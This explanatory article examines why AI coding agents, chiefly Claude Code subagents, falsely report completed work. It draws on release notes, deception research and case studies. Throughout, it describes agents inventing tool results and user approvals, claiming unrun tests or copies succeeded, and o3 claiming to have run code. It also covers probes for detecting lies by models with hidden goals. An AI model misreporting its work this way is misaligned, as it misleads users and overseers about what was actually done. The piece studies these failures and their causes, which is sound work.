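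Since September, Claude Code has indented a subagent's result and placed it under a header that identifies it as subagent output before passing it to the parent. Anthropic says this is meant to stop text in the result from being mistaken for the session's own instructions. For example, a subagent might quote a web page containing the words "the user has approved the deployment". In auto mode, where a classifier decides which actions can go ahead without asking the user, a subagent must also report through a dedicated call that the classifier reviews.

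### What the release notes record

Claude Code's release notes for summer 2026 list faults at nearly all of these steps. Anthropic fixed the six in this table between 23 June and 15 July. The notes describe the faults, but the false reports in the last column are inferences about what an agent would probably write. They use the row-checking subagent as an example where it fits.

| Version | Old behaviour | New behaviour | False report it invited |
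|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.187 (23 June) | Stop notices did not correctly show who had stopped an agent | The notice attributes the stop correctly | "You stopped the subagent." |
| 2.1.199 (2 July) | An API error came back as a successful result | The parent receives the error | "The subagent completed the check." |
| 2.1.199 (2 July) | A subagent cut off by a rate limit or server error failed silently | The parent receives the partial work | "The subagent didn't get anything done." |
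| 2.1.200 (3 July) | A subagent cut off before writing any text returned an empty result | The subagent's run fails | "The subagent found no mismatches." |
| 2.1.205 (8 July) | Notices did not mention whether a person had given any input | Notices state that no human input has occurred | "You approved the deletion." |
| 2.1.211 (15 July) | Claude could fabricate results for agents that were still running | Claude gives their status and waits | "The subagent found two mismatched rows." |

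The clearest case of a wrong record is the API errors that subagents returned as successes, such as Anthropic's example, "usage limit reached". A parent agent that relied on the success label would report a check that hadn't happened, even though its report matched the harness's record. This mistake would be less excusable if the result's text was the error message itself, because an attentive model could have noticed the contradiction. The release note doesn't reproduce the text.

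Losing partial work could affect more than the report. If a subagent edited three files before hitting a rate limit, those edits would stay on disk, and the parent, having received nothing, might start the task over. Returning the partial work is clearly better, but an unfinished answer can then look finished, as with the "300 rows copied" line. The entry does not mention a label for partial work like the notice that Claude Code adds to incomplete replies.

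NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, from the next day, covers one remaining case, in which a subagent that hit a rate limit before writing any text still returned an empty result. This failure is particularly bad when the subagent's job is to look for problems, because the parent would have nothing to pass on whether the search never ran or found nothing.

The correction to Claude Code's stop notices also replaced the phrase "came to rest" with "finished" or "stopped". The old phrase could describe either an agent that completed its work or one that somebody killed halfway, so a parent agent could have misunderstood how a subagent's run ended as well as who ended it. If Claude wrongly believes that the user stopped a subagent, it may drop the task out of deference when it should restart it.

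As of version 2.1.205, each background notice includes a statement that no person has given any input. According to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.205*, this is meant to keep Claude from acting on fabricated approvals in the transcript. The statement may have been needed because a notice can start a new turn without the user having typed anything. It is unclear from the entry whether Claude wrote the approvals itself or they came from other text in the transcript. In either case, a fabricated approval is more dangerous than a bad summary, because Claude could act on it first and cite it afterwards.

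Two earlier changes dealt with the same problem in messages between agents. In June, Anthropic stopped treating messages relayed from other Claude sessions as carrying the user's authority. Version 2.1.198 let subagents accept ordinary direction from the agent that launched them, but an agent's message never counts as the user's approval. Three such changes in about five weeks suggest that it is hard to tell who approved an action from a transcript to which people, agents and the harness all add text.

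The fabricated results in version 2.1.211 differ from the other five faults because the record was probably adequate. Claude had a launch result and no completion notice, so it could have written that the subagent hadn't finished. Anthropic says Claude now waits for the real completion "instead of fabricating results".

The fix seems to have been at least partly a change to Claude's instructions. Tech Dev Notes lists stronger rules for the release, saying that Claude must not invent, summarise or structure results before the real completion notice. The fault became known soon after Anthropic had made background subagents the default and told Claude to keep working while they ran. Those changes would have given Claude more opportunities to describe unfinished work, though the notes don't link them to the fault.

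So this one fault counts against the view that agents misreport only when the harness misleads them, but it isn't good evidence that they intend to deceive. A model that expects a result and has been asked for one may just produce likely text, and a one-line release note has too little detail to tell whether that or something worse happened.

Release notes are good evidence that a fault existed, since a company has little reason to announce fixes for problems it never had. They also give a date by which Anthropic believed it had fixed the fault. They do not show how often the fault occurred, since rare and common faults get the same single line, or how many parent agents repeated the false information and how many users believed them. Comparing companies by their number of entries would be unfair, because a company that documents its fixes thoroughly would look worse than one that writes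 "bug fixes and reliability improvements".

A fix listed in release notes does not always cover every cause of a problem. According to Claude Marketplaces (2026), a fix in version 2.1.191 "permanently" prevented background agents from coming back after a user had stopped them. Version 2.1.199, released eight days later, fixed another bug that let a stopped agent come back.

Some cloud sessions stayed asleep after a container restart lost their scheduled wake-up. Anthropic fixed this and then reverted the fix on 7 October, noting that "Claude is no longer told, and the session stays asleep". If an agent in such a session had promised to check the copy in an hour, it will not do so, and nothing in its context will show that it missed the check.

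### Several agents at once

When several agents work at the same time, the parent agent's summary can be wrong even if every message in its context is accurate.

The order of notices is one reason. Suppose one subagent changes the layout of the new table while another runs the tests. The tests finish first, but the harness delivers their notice second, perhaps because the parent was in the middle of a tool call. The parent reads "layout changed", then "all tests pass", and reports that the tests pass with the new layout, although they ran against the old one. Since May, Claude Code's completion notices for subagents have included the elapsed time, for example "3h 2m 5s", as NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.144* shows. A duration helps only if the parent also knows when each subagent started, whereas a finishing time in every notice would show which subagent finished first.

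Since February, stopping all agents with one key press has produced a single combined notice instead of one per agent, according to changelogs-info's *v2.1.53* (2026). This reduces clutter, but it also means the parent depends on that one notice to list every agent correctly, including any that finished just before the user pressed the key.

Reused names cause similar confusion. Agents in Claude Code message each other by name, and a restarted agent could take the name of an earlier one. Until version 2.1.199, a message could then go silently to the wrong agent. A parent agent might report "I told the reviewer to skip the archive table" when a different reviewer had received the instruction. Claude Code now detects the mismatch and asks the sender to choose again. Since August, it has also kept interactive session names unique on each machine.

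Some messages reached nobody. In August, Anthropic fixed several cases in which a message to another session failed while the sender had reason to think it had arrived:

- The receiving session refused messages, and the sender got a silent success.
- A burst of messages overflowed the recipient's inbox, and the tool reported them as sent.
- A message was too large to deliver, and Claude Code dropped it without an error.

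In each case "I've told the other agent" would have been false, and in the first two the tool's response supported the false claim. Replies can also reach the wrong agent. If a subagent writes to another session, the reply goes to the parent's conversation, so the parent may receive an answer to a question it never asked while the subagent doesn't get the answer. Since late August, the tool result has warned the subagent of this.

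Shared files are harder, because the agents may never exchange a message. Two subagents might each rewrite the same settings file. The first adds a timeout and reports it. The second, working from an older copy, adds a retry limit, reports that, and overwrites the first one's change. Both reports were true when the subagents wrote them, but a parent that combines them will report a timeout that is no longer in the file. Since August, Claude Code has let newer models overwrite an existing file that they haven't read in the session, which removes one chance to notice another agent's edit.

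The usual protection is to give each agent a worktree, a separate working copy of the same code repository. This only works if the agent's commands run in that copy. Until version 2.1.203, Claude Code sometimes ran a subagent's shell commands in the parent's copy instead of its own. The subagent could edit its files, run the tests, see them pass and report success, even though the tests had run on code without its edits. Everything in its context would support the report, and only the directory in which the tests ran would show the mistake.

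A parent agent may also lose track of agents that are still working. The same release fixed the tools for stopping a background agent and reading its output, which had failed to find agents that another agent had started. A parent that got "not found" might reasonably have reported that the agent was gone. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.193* lists a different fault, in which moving the main turn to the background could start a phantom subagent, labelled "general-purpose (resumed)", that re-ran the main conversation. If the subagent repeated an action, the main agent could truthfully deny having done it twice, even though the user would find it done twice.

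Background agents are hard to stop reliably because they are built to survive crashes. A supervising process restarts an agent that dies, and it may begin the restart just before the user's stop request arrives. In version 2.1.199 Anthropic fixed a race in which such a restart silently undid the stop. A day later it fixed a bug in which background sessions, restarted after stalling, re-ran a turn the user had cancelled with Esc. In both cases, "the agent has stopped" would have been true for a moment, and the user would have had good reason to keep believing it after it became false.

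Even a stop that works may cover less than the user expects. Since 30 September, pressing Stop in the VS Code extension has ended only the current turn, and background agents keep running until the user stops them individually. If any are still running, an agent that sees a record of the interruption and reports "everything has stopped" would be wrong.

A restart matters most when the work isn't safe to repeat. Until version 2.1.203, returning to Claude Code's list of agents could silently stop subagents that were still running and rerun their prompts from scratch. If a subagent had already copied 312 rows of the table, the new run would have started again at row 1, with no memory of the old one. Its final message, "I copied 500 rows", would have been accurate about its own work, but the copy would have held 812 rows.

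## Theory: missing information and dishonesty as causes of false reports

A restarted subagent might report copying 500 rows into a table without any information that an earlier run had left 312 there. The report would mislead its reader, but it would not be a lie. Under most definitions, whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believed, and this is much harder to establish for a language model than for a person.

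### Lying, error, deception and confabulation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A lie can therefore turn out to be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner lies to mislead his interrogators, telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. Someone who sincerely says something false is mistaken but not lying.

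This definition excludes some reports that readers would object to. Leaving out a failed step isn't a lie, because the agent makes no statement about it. A true statement chosen to mislead, such as "I ran the test suite" from an agent that saw the tests fail, isn't a lie either. Both can still be deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. It contrasts this with conditioned deception, where the behaviour misleads but is only an instinctive or learned response, as when an opossum plays dead. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably another example.

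People confabulate when they tell a story that they sincerely believe but that the relevant evidence doesn't support, as Bortolotti explains in *Stranger than Fiction* (2017). In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they mentioned features such as softness or colour. They didn't know the real cause, but they gave an answer instead of saying "I don't know".

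A confabulation can be true by accident, as *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* also points out about memory. An agent that receives no result but reports "500 rows copied" has therefore done something like confabulating, even if all 500 rows arrived. The comparison is loose because it is unclear whether a model can be sincere in the way a person can.

### Belief and the record

On a belief-based account, an agent is dishonest when it states something it believes to be false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* instead uses a record-based account, in which a report fails when the agent's own record contradicts it. This approach requires no inference about intent and doesn't depend on whether the task succeeded.

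People can use the record-based account to determine whether an agent's reports are reliable, and can apply it to thousands of sessions, but they can't use it to determine why a report was false. The reason affects what to fix and how far to trust the agent elsewhere. An agent that overlooked a failed test needs a better way of reading its results, while one that knew about the failure and hid it might also hide other things, including some that no log would reveal.

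To settle whether an agent lied, one needs evidence of what it believed. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three kinds:

- The context contains clear evidence for the fact, such as a tool result.
- The model states the fact once the pressure to say otherwise is gone.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

The test based on context would classify almost every overclaim as a knowing falsehood. That is a sensible shortcut for labelling short transcripts, but it assumes that a competent model has taken in whatever its context clearly states. In a long session, the model might have missed the relevant line, so the test can't distinguish an oversight from a lie.

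### Five causes of a false report

| Cause | Example | Does the context contradict the report? | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact was never in the context | "500 rows copied", after a call with no result | No | No, if the agent is guessing |
| The context stated the fact wrongly | "The check passed", after the harness labelled an error as a success | No | No |
| The fact was there, but the model didn't use it | "All tests pass", with a failure buried in a long output | Yes | No |
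| The model used the fact and knowingly contradicted it | "All tests pass", after deciding to hide a failure | Yes | Yes |
| Training rewarded confident completion claims | "All tests pass", as a habitual way to end a task | Often | Only if the model represents the claim as false |

If a report contradicts what is in the model's context, missing or wrong information can't be the whole explanation. A report that contradicts only the log is weaker evidence against that explanation, because the model may never have seen the logged result.

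Wrong information in the context can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim and concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about its identity. If so, Gemini was not lying when it said it was Qwen. A harness that labels a failed subagent's result as a success could mislead a parent agent in much the same way.

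*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a wrong answer a "semantic illusion" if the model can answer the same question, or an equivalent one, correctly without further training. In such cases the model has the fact but fails to use it. The paper reserves "confabulation" for errors that persist however the prompt or sampling settings are changed. That term fits facts a model never learned in training better than it fits a missing tool result, because the harness can supply the result at any time.

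Of the causes of false reports, training is the hardest to classify as either ignorance or dishonesty. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the words as a reflex, with no internal sense that they are false. An agent's report that "all tests pass" could be a reflex of this kind.

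*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests two ways that training could produce such a habit. Graders may reward a convincing claim as if it were finished work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported, so the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming it. The model's claims would then diverge from its work only on longer or more tedious tasks. The paper didn't test either explanation. Graders that reward convincing claims might also teach a model to lie knowingly, so a bad reward doesn't by itself show that the false claims are a reflex.

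### Two histories with the same context

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, model an agent as a partial observer. It can't see the true state of the world, so it acts on a belief state that it updates from its observations and memory. This limits how accurate its reports can be.

Suppose that in one history the 500-row copy finished just before the user pressed Stop, and in another it died at row 312. In both, the harness writes "cancelled by user" and nothing else differs in the context. Let c(h) be the context that history h produces, and let π(r | c) be the probability that the model writes report r when it reads context c. Then

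if c(h₁) = c(h₂), then π(r | c(h₁)) = π(r | c(h₂)) for every report r.

The model may write different reports on different runs, but this randomness is independent of which history occurred. The argument holds only if c contains everything that reaches the model, including any earlier reasoning or internal state that the provider carries forward.

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same argument against compaction in *KVMEM*. If two histories shrink to the same summary, a model that has only the summary can't distinguish between them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an older example, the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model can't predict "her mind" after one and "his mind" after the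 other. If the two openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

Now suppose that, across all the histories that produce a given context, the action finished with probability p. The model reports "done" with probability q and "not done" otherwise. Its chance of being right is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This is an average of p and 1 − p, weighted by q, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If p is 0.7, a model that always reports "done" is right 70% of the time, and one that always reports "not done" is right 30% of the time. A model that reports "done" in 70% of cases, to match the odds, is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

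A more capable model can't beat 70% either. It might notice a clue that a weaker model would miss, such as how long the command ran, but then the two contexts were not identical.

The limit applies only to an unqualified "done" or "not done". "I don't know whether the copy finished" is true in both histories. "It probably finished, but I haven't checked" is also true in both and gives the user more information, provided the agent has some basis for the estimate.

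The limit no longer applies if the agent checks the world, because the two histories then produce different contexts. Counting the rows returns 500 in one history and 312 in the other. If a check is right 95% of the time in either history, an agent that follows it will be right 95% of the time.

Models may have learned to guess rather than say they don't know. Kalai and colleagues note that if a test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing always gives a higher expected score. If there is a 70% chance that an action finished, answering "done" earns 0.7 points on average, compared with zero for "unknown".

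They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 0.75, the deduction is 3 points, and a "done" report with a 70% chance of being correct earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so "unknown" becomes the better report. If t is 0.5, the deduction is 1 point, and "done" still earns an average of 0.4.

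"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". This explains guessed answers better than guessed summaries of an agent's own work. SWE-bench, for example, grades an agent's code by running tests, so a false final message does not raise the agent's score.

### Is a flat guess a lie?

An agent that lacks the information can't be blamed for not knowing whether the copy finished, but it is still at fault for reporting an unqualified "done" when it could have written "unknown" from the same context. That claim is unjustified, though on a belief-based account of dishonesty it usually isn't dishonest.

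An agent whose confidence matches the odds is 70% sure the copy finished. Marsili's *Lying and Certainty* discusses a politician who flatly asserts that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction while being only 75% sure. Marsili judges the statement misleading but not a lie, because lying requires the speaker to think the statement more likely false than true. By that test, the agent wouldn't be lying if it flatly reported "done", but it would be if it flatly reported "not done", even though that report makes its work look worse.

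Other philosophers define lying differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Shiffrin's view that people who are agnostic about a claim and assert it without qualification are lying. An agent that is 70% confident its task is done is arguably not agnostic, but one at 50% would be. Marsili would still not call an unqualified "done" at 50% a lie, and classes assertions by speakers who have no opinion about their truth as bullshit. *Gradual Lies* (Jung, 2026) argues that lying comes in degrees because both belief and commitment do. On that view, an unqualified "done" at 70% might be a lie to a small degree.

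The unhedged claim is therefore a fault on either account, but most belief-based definitions would call it overconfidence. How serious it is depends on p, since nobody expects an agent to hedge a claim that is 99.9% certain. The criticism also assumes that the agent could have noticed that information was missing. It could if its record showed a launch result but no completion notice. If the harness wrongly recorded the action as "completed", or compaction removed every trace of an interruption, the agent had no reason to hedge.

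### Telling the causes apart

The five causes should lead to different results when the agent's situation is changed. The table gives the most likely result for each cause acting alone, though several may combine in real sessions.

| Cause | Correct record added to the context | Direct question about the action | More reward for admitting failure | Reasoning and internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
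| Fact missing | False reports mostly stop | Agent admits the gap or guesses again | More reports of "unknown" | A guess or an assumption |
| Fact stated wrongly | False reports mostly stop, if the wrong text goes | Agent repeats the error and can cite its source | Little change | Reliance on the wrong text |
| Fact not used | Little change, unless the fact becomes easier to notice | Agent often corrects itself | Little change, unless it leads to more checking | No mention of the fact, or a misreading |
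| Fact knowingly contradicted | False reports continue | Denial or confession | Fewer false reports, if reward was the motive | Signs that the model represents the truth |
| Trained habit | False reports continue | Often a correct answer, since the question may not trigger the habit | Change only after retraining | No plan to mislead and no sign of a known falsehood |

Restoring the record distinguishes missing or wrong information from the other three causes of false reports, but only when the action failed. If the restored result shows success, an agent that always claims success will report correctly, and the restored record will seem to be the reason.

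Adding a record can also make a fact the agent had overlooked more prominent, so an oversight can be mistaken for missing information. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examines agents that write themselves a lesson after each failed attempt and read it before the next. It uses existing logs of gpt-3.5-turbo doing simulated household tasks. In 16 cases where the lessons had become repetitive, none of the 121 lessons named the object the task was about, although every attempt began with the correct task description. One agent, told to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, wrote 14 lessons about a tomato and a microwave.

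Dixit and colleagues then had a program extract the failed actions from the record and insert them into the prompt for each lesson. The share of lessons naming the right object rose to 86%. But the new prompt also restated the task, which may account for much of the gain. A newer model, gpt-4o-mini, named the right object every time under the original procedure, so the result may have little relevance to current agents.

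Asking a direct question is easy, but the answer is another self-report. Smith and colleagues point out that a model that is keeping up a lie may also lie when questioned. Honest models sometimes falsely confess, and Cooney and colleagues had to discard such cases when they built training data by asking models whether they had lied. An agent may also take "Did the copy really finish?" as a hint that it didn't, and retract its claim without checking its record again.

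Checking whether the agent acts on the fact it denied may be more informative. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to believe that its user was female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When they asked it to translate a sentence into French, it used feminine forms. Similarly, if an agent reports that the copy finished and then resumes it from row 313, it probably had the right information when it wrote the report.

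A model that lies to earn a reward might stop as soon as its instructions credibly promise a larger reward for admitting failure, but a habit of false reporting learned in training should persist until further training weakens it. That further training could also teach the model to admit failures that never happened, so one has to check its reports on work that succeeded too.

Some evidence suggests that rewarding models for admitting failure isn't enough to prevent false reports. OpenAI responded to its o3 model's false claims about its own actions by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. GPT-5.6 models, released later, still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of the OverclaimBench runs in which they had left files unread. The training may still have lowered that rate. The reviews were also possible to complete, and learning to admit that a task is impossible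 may not teach a model to admit that it skipped part of one.

A model's written reasoning can provide the clearest evidence of a lie, when the model states the truth there and then plans to conceal it. Finding no such plan is much weaker evidence that the model was honest. Smith and colleagues note that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove the answer, and that a model might deceive without writing anything down.

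Researchers have therefore trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes on 13 models that they had fine-tuned to deny hidden behaviours. On prompted lies, the probes had median balanced accuracies of 0.85 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. On the fine-tuned models, these fell to 0.52 and 0.65. A separate model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify that the models held the hidden beliefs.

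Hollinsworth and colleagues later did much better, using about 153,000 training transcripts and a probe that reads activations from many layers and tokens at once. They tested it on two models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the written reasoning removed, the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. This is good evidence that activations can sometimes reveal a lie that the text doesn't.

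It is less clear what a probe would reveal about an ordinary overclaim. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs mainly on statements that contradict the context, and they counted all of these as knowing falsehoods. Researchers would want to test such a probe on models that had demonstrably missed a fact before using it to separate lies from oversights. A negative result is also weak evidence that an overclaim comes from a trained habit, because the probe could have missed a lie.

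## Bug reports, case studies and records of real sessions

Most ways of telling these causes apart require rerunning the agent under changed conditions. A real session usually leaves only a transcript, a user's complaint and perhaps the agent's own explanation. These records can show that agents make false reports in ordinary use, but they rarely show why.

### OpenAI's o3 and discarded reasoning

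In April 2025 the non-profit lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a report on its tests of o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model. Transluce gave o3 no tool for running code, so the model made no tool calls and no tool results were missing. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, in one case on a laptop of its own. In another conversation a user asked for a large prime number, and o3 supplied one that it claimed to have tested. When the user objected that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake.

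Transluce suggested several causes, some of which concerned training. For example, rewarding correct final answers may encourage guessing. Another suggested cause was that o3 could no longer read its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it may have made up a plausible explanation.

Lost reasoning can explain only some of the false claims. Young compared several providers' documentation and understands that models typically lose their reasoning between user turns but keep it between tool calls. Lost reasoning could therefore explain a bad answer to a follow-up question, but not a false claim made in the same turn as the reasoning. Halstead and Westover studied same-turn claims in o3-mini, a smaller model. When they asked it to do things it couldn't, such as follow a program exactly, step by step, its reasoning frequently showed what they call intentional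 deception.

OpenAI later ran an automated monitor over its models' reasoning in production conversations. In August 2025, it reported signs of deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning model. Such a monitor can catch some knowing falsehoods, but the figures also include deception unrelated to reports of completed work.

In spring 2026, a bug in Claude Code created something close to a test of the lost-reasoning explanation. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a change on 26 March was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. But Claude Code also cleared it on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning from the current turn. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

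Users had complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic doesn't mention invented actions or false claims of completion. This fault should have produced many such complaints if losing its reasoning were enough to make a model invent its past. But Claude could still read its tool calls and their results, even without its reasons for them, whereas o3 had no actions to read about. Claude Code also used a lower default reasoning effort for most of the same period, so a complaint from those weeks could have either cause.

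Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug, partly because an unrelated change hid it in most command-line sessions. A user with only one strange transcript would have had little chance of telling whether the cause was this bug or a worse model.

### Killed commands recorded as confirmed results

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (Tamba, 2026) describes the case most like the row-312 example. Commands in Claude Code timed out after printing some output and ended with exit code 143, which shows that a termination signal stopped them. When Claude Code compacted the session, the summary presented that output as confirmed results. Later sessions started from the summary and repeated the claim without checking it.

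A guide for Codex users, also titled *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026), describes the cases in more detail. In its example, the summary recorded two iterations of a job as successful, but the output file contained eleven errors and no successful entries. In one documented case, a session running Claude Opus 4.6 inherited a false confirmation from an earlier session running Opus 4.7. According to the guide, such a claim can spread to chat interfaces and other programs without any indication that it came from a killed command.

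Tamba found four instances in 48 hours of work but gives no rate. Estimating one would require knowing how many commands the harness killed and how many of those the summaries described correctly. The four cases suggest that people who run long batch jobs should take the problem seriously, but this workflow may have been unusually prone to it.

Tamba attributes the error to a confusion between observation and persistence, in which the agent treated terminal output as data saved to disk. The guide also says the problem isn't hallucination, because the agent faithfully recorded what it saw. That description fits the session that inherited the summary, since the false statement was already in its context, but it fits the model that wrote the summary less well. If the exit code was still in the history, that model had evidence that the command had died and left that out of the summary.

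So a false report can result from one model run overlooking a fact and the next receiving wrong information, without either intending to deceive anyone.

Controlled studies of compaction have found similar errors. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), the agent acted on a specific summary entry in 29 of 35 failed runs, and tool outputs supported only four of those entries. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) concludes that compaction can change the meaning of information it retains.

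The guide's main remedy is a hook that replaces a killed command's result with a warning that any earlier output is unverified. This would probably have prevented Tamba's cases, but it also discards the output. In the row-312 example, the agent would learn that the script had been killed but would lose the line "300 rows copied", which was true and useful. Adding the warning to the output instead of replacing it would preserve that line.

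### Invented results on Claude Opus 4.8

In mid-2026, users reported that when Claude Code cancelled the remaining calls in a parallel batch, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes invented results for them.

*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a user's guide to the problem, summarises two reports from Claude Code's public issue tracker. In issue 63538, a partly cancelled batch left gaps in the results, and the model fabricated tool output and an instruction from the user. In issue 63884, the model began describing results before its parallel tasks had finished. By 3 June, the issues had 15 and 11 reactions from other users, which shows some shared interest but not how often the failure occurred.

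*Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week* (Yurukusa, 2026), by the same developer, gives further examples. When a user asked for a flight price, the model answered $891 per person before the search had returned. The search then gave about $645. In some reports, the model promised not to do this again and did it in the next turn. On 10 June, another user checked a session's raw log and found that the model had claimed to have run a tool it had never called.

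These failures need different explanations. In the flight example, the model guessed the price because it was missing from the context, although the context showed that no result had arrived. For a cancelled call, the explanation depends on what the harness returned. According to the guide, the result may be empty or contain a cancellation notice. If the result reads "Cancelled" and the model reports success, its report contradicts the record.

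A missing tool result can't explain the invented user instruction, because the user's actual messages were presumably still in the context. It can't easily explain the tool call that never happened either, except perhaps if the agent attempted the call but got the format wrong. Users had also reported calls that Claude Code couldn't parse, and if Claude Code left such a call out of the log, the log would show no sign of the attempt.

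Yurukusa had found no announcement of a fix by 12 June. Anthropic's July release note about fabricated results from background agents doesn't mention cancelled batches.

Users reportedly saw the problem rarely or never after switching back to Opus 4.7. If so, the harness can't be the whole explanation, because both models would have received the same text after a cancellation. Opus 4.8 must also have been more likely to fill in what that text left out.

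The evidence for the comparison is thin. The guide cites issue 64153, but Yurukusa's other article lists that issue among reports of excessive token use, not invented results. Yurukusa also says there was no controlled test. Yurukusa sells a handbook on false completion claims, which is a reason for some caution about how the guide frames the problem.

Users may also have changed how they worked when they changed models. Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 alongside a feature that can run hundreds of parallel subagents in one session. A model that makes more parallel calls has more of them cancelled, so Opus 4.8 could invent more results even if it handled each cancellation as well as Opus 4.7 did. A useful comparison would give both models the same partly cancelled batch many times.

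Training could explain a real difference. Ronacher, who investigated malformed tool calls in newer Claude models, suspects that Anthropic now trains its models in a harness much like Claude Code, where they learn which mistakes the harness tolerates. When he continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 produced malformed calls about 20% of the time. Removing the earlier reasoning halved that rate. A model could also learn to carry on past a missing result if training rarely penalized this, though Ronacher's evidence concerns malformed calls rather than false reports.

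By contrast, Anthropic's launch page reports that Opus 4.8 had a substantially lower rate of misaligned behaviour than Opus 4.7 in the company's own tests. Both accounts could be right, because a broad test of behaviour may include few cancelled batches.

Other harnesses have drawn similar complaints. In one report about Antigravity, Google's agent-based code editor, the agent announced success, but the files it was supposed to create were not on disk. The missing files show that the claim was false, but not where the error began. The agent may never have called the tool, or the tool may have returned success without writing anything, as some commands did in the *RECEIPT* tests. The files could also have gone to another directory. The tool result that the agent read would be needed to distinguish these cases.

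### Developers' complaints in 20,574 sessions

Bug reports describe cases that somebody chose to report. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, instead searched 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done.

Tang and colleagues collected 14,789 of the sessions from public GitHub repositories where developers had saved their chat histories with a tool called SpecStory. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a set of command-line sessions from developers who had opted in to public logging. The sessions cover 1,639 repositories and run from September 2024 to April 2026.

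GPT-5.4 first extracted 29,896 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass removed those without enough evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. GPT-5.4 then labelled the form and cause of each episode. On a sample of 100, its labels matched the experts' agreed labels 84% of the time for form and 72% for cause.

Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes, or roughly 3,600. The share was higher for command-line sessions (26.66%) than for code editors (20.36%). These are shares of complaints, not of sessions or final reports, so they can't be compared with the 37% found earlier for sampled work reports.

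Many of the episodes probably had nothing to do with interrupted actions. In a typical one, the agent says a user interface feature works, and the developer replies that it still fails. The agent may have edited the code correctly as far as it could tell and never seen the interface. Other agents claimed that tests, uploads or deployments had succeeded when they hadn't. In 27.56% of the self-reporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, typically by reporting that it had met a condition despite visible evidence that it hadn't. Missing information doesn't explain those episodes well, unless the evidence became visible only after the agent's report.

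GPT-5.4 couldn't determine the cause of 48.17% of the self-reporting episodes. Its list of causes had no entry for a missing or wrong tool result. The closest was context loss, where the agent fails to carry something forward from an earlier turn, which applied to only 4.30% of all episodes. The list also had no separate category for agents that knowingly lied.

The way Tang and colleagues prepared the transcripts made the cause harder to find. To keep sessions manageable, they cut the middle out of long agent turns, and in very long sessions they kept only 500 characters per turn. They also merged subagents' output into the main agent's turns. The shortening could easily have removed a cancellation notice from the middle of a long turn before GPT-5.4 read the transcript.

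Tang and colleagues cite an earlier finding from the SWE-chat sessions that users interrupt agents mid-turn in 5% of interactions. At that rate, a long session could include several interruptions, but they don't report how many false self-reports followed an interruption. They recommend recording more than the conversation, such as snapshots of the project's files, so that researchers can find causes that don't appear in a chat log.

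Inaccurate self-reporting also grew as a share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of misalignment per user turn fell over the same months, so agents did not necessarily make more false reports. The rise was not statistically significant within command-line sessions or code editors taken separately, and part of it may reflect the growing share of command-line sessions.

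### What the companies find in their own sessions

A company that monitors its own staff's sessions can find false reports that no user complained about. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had Claude screen 886 sessions in which staff had used a near-final version in Claude Code. Staff then grouped the problems by hand. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an article about the model's system card, gives the counts:

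- The model stated unverified guesses as fact 41 times.
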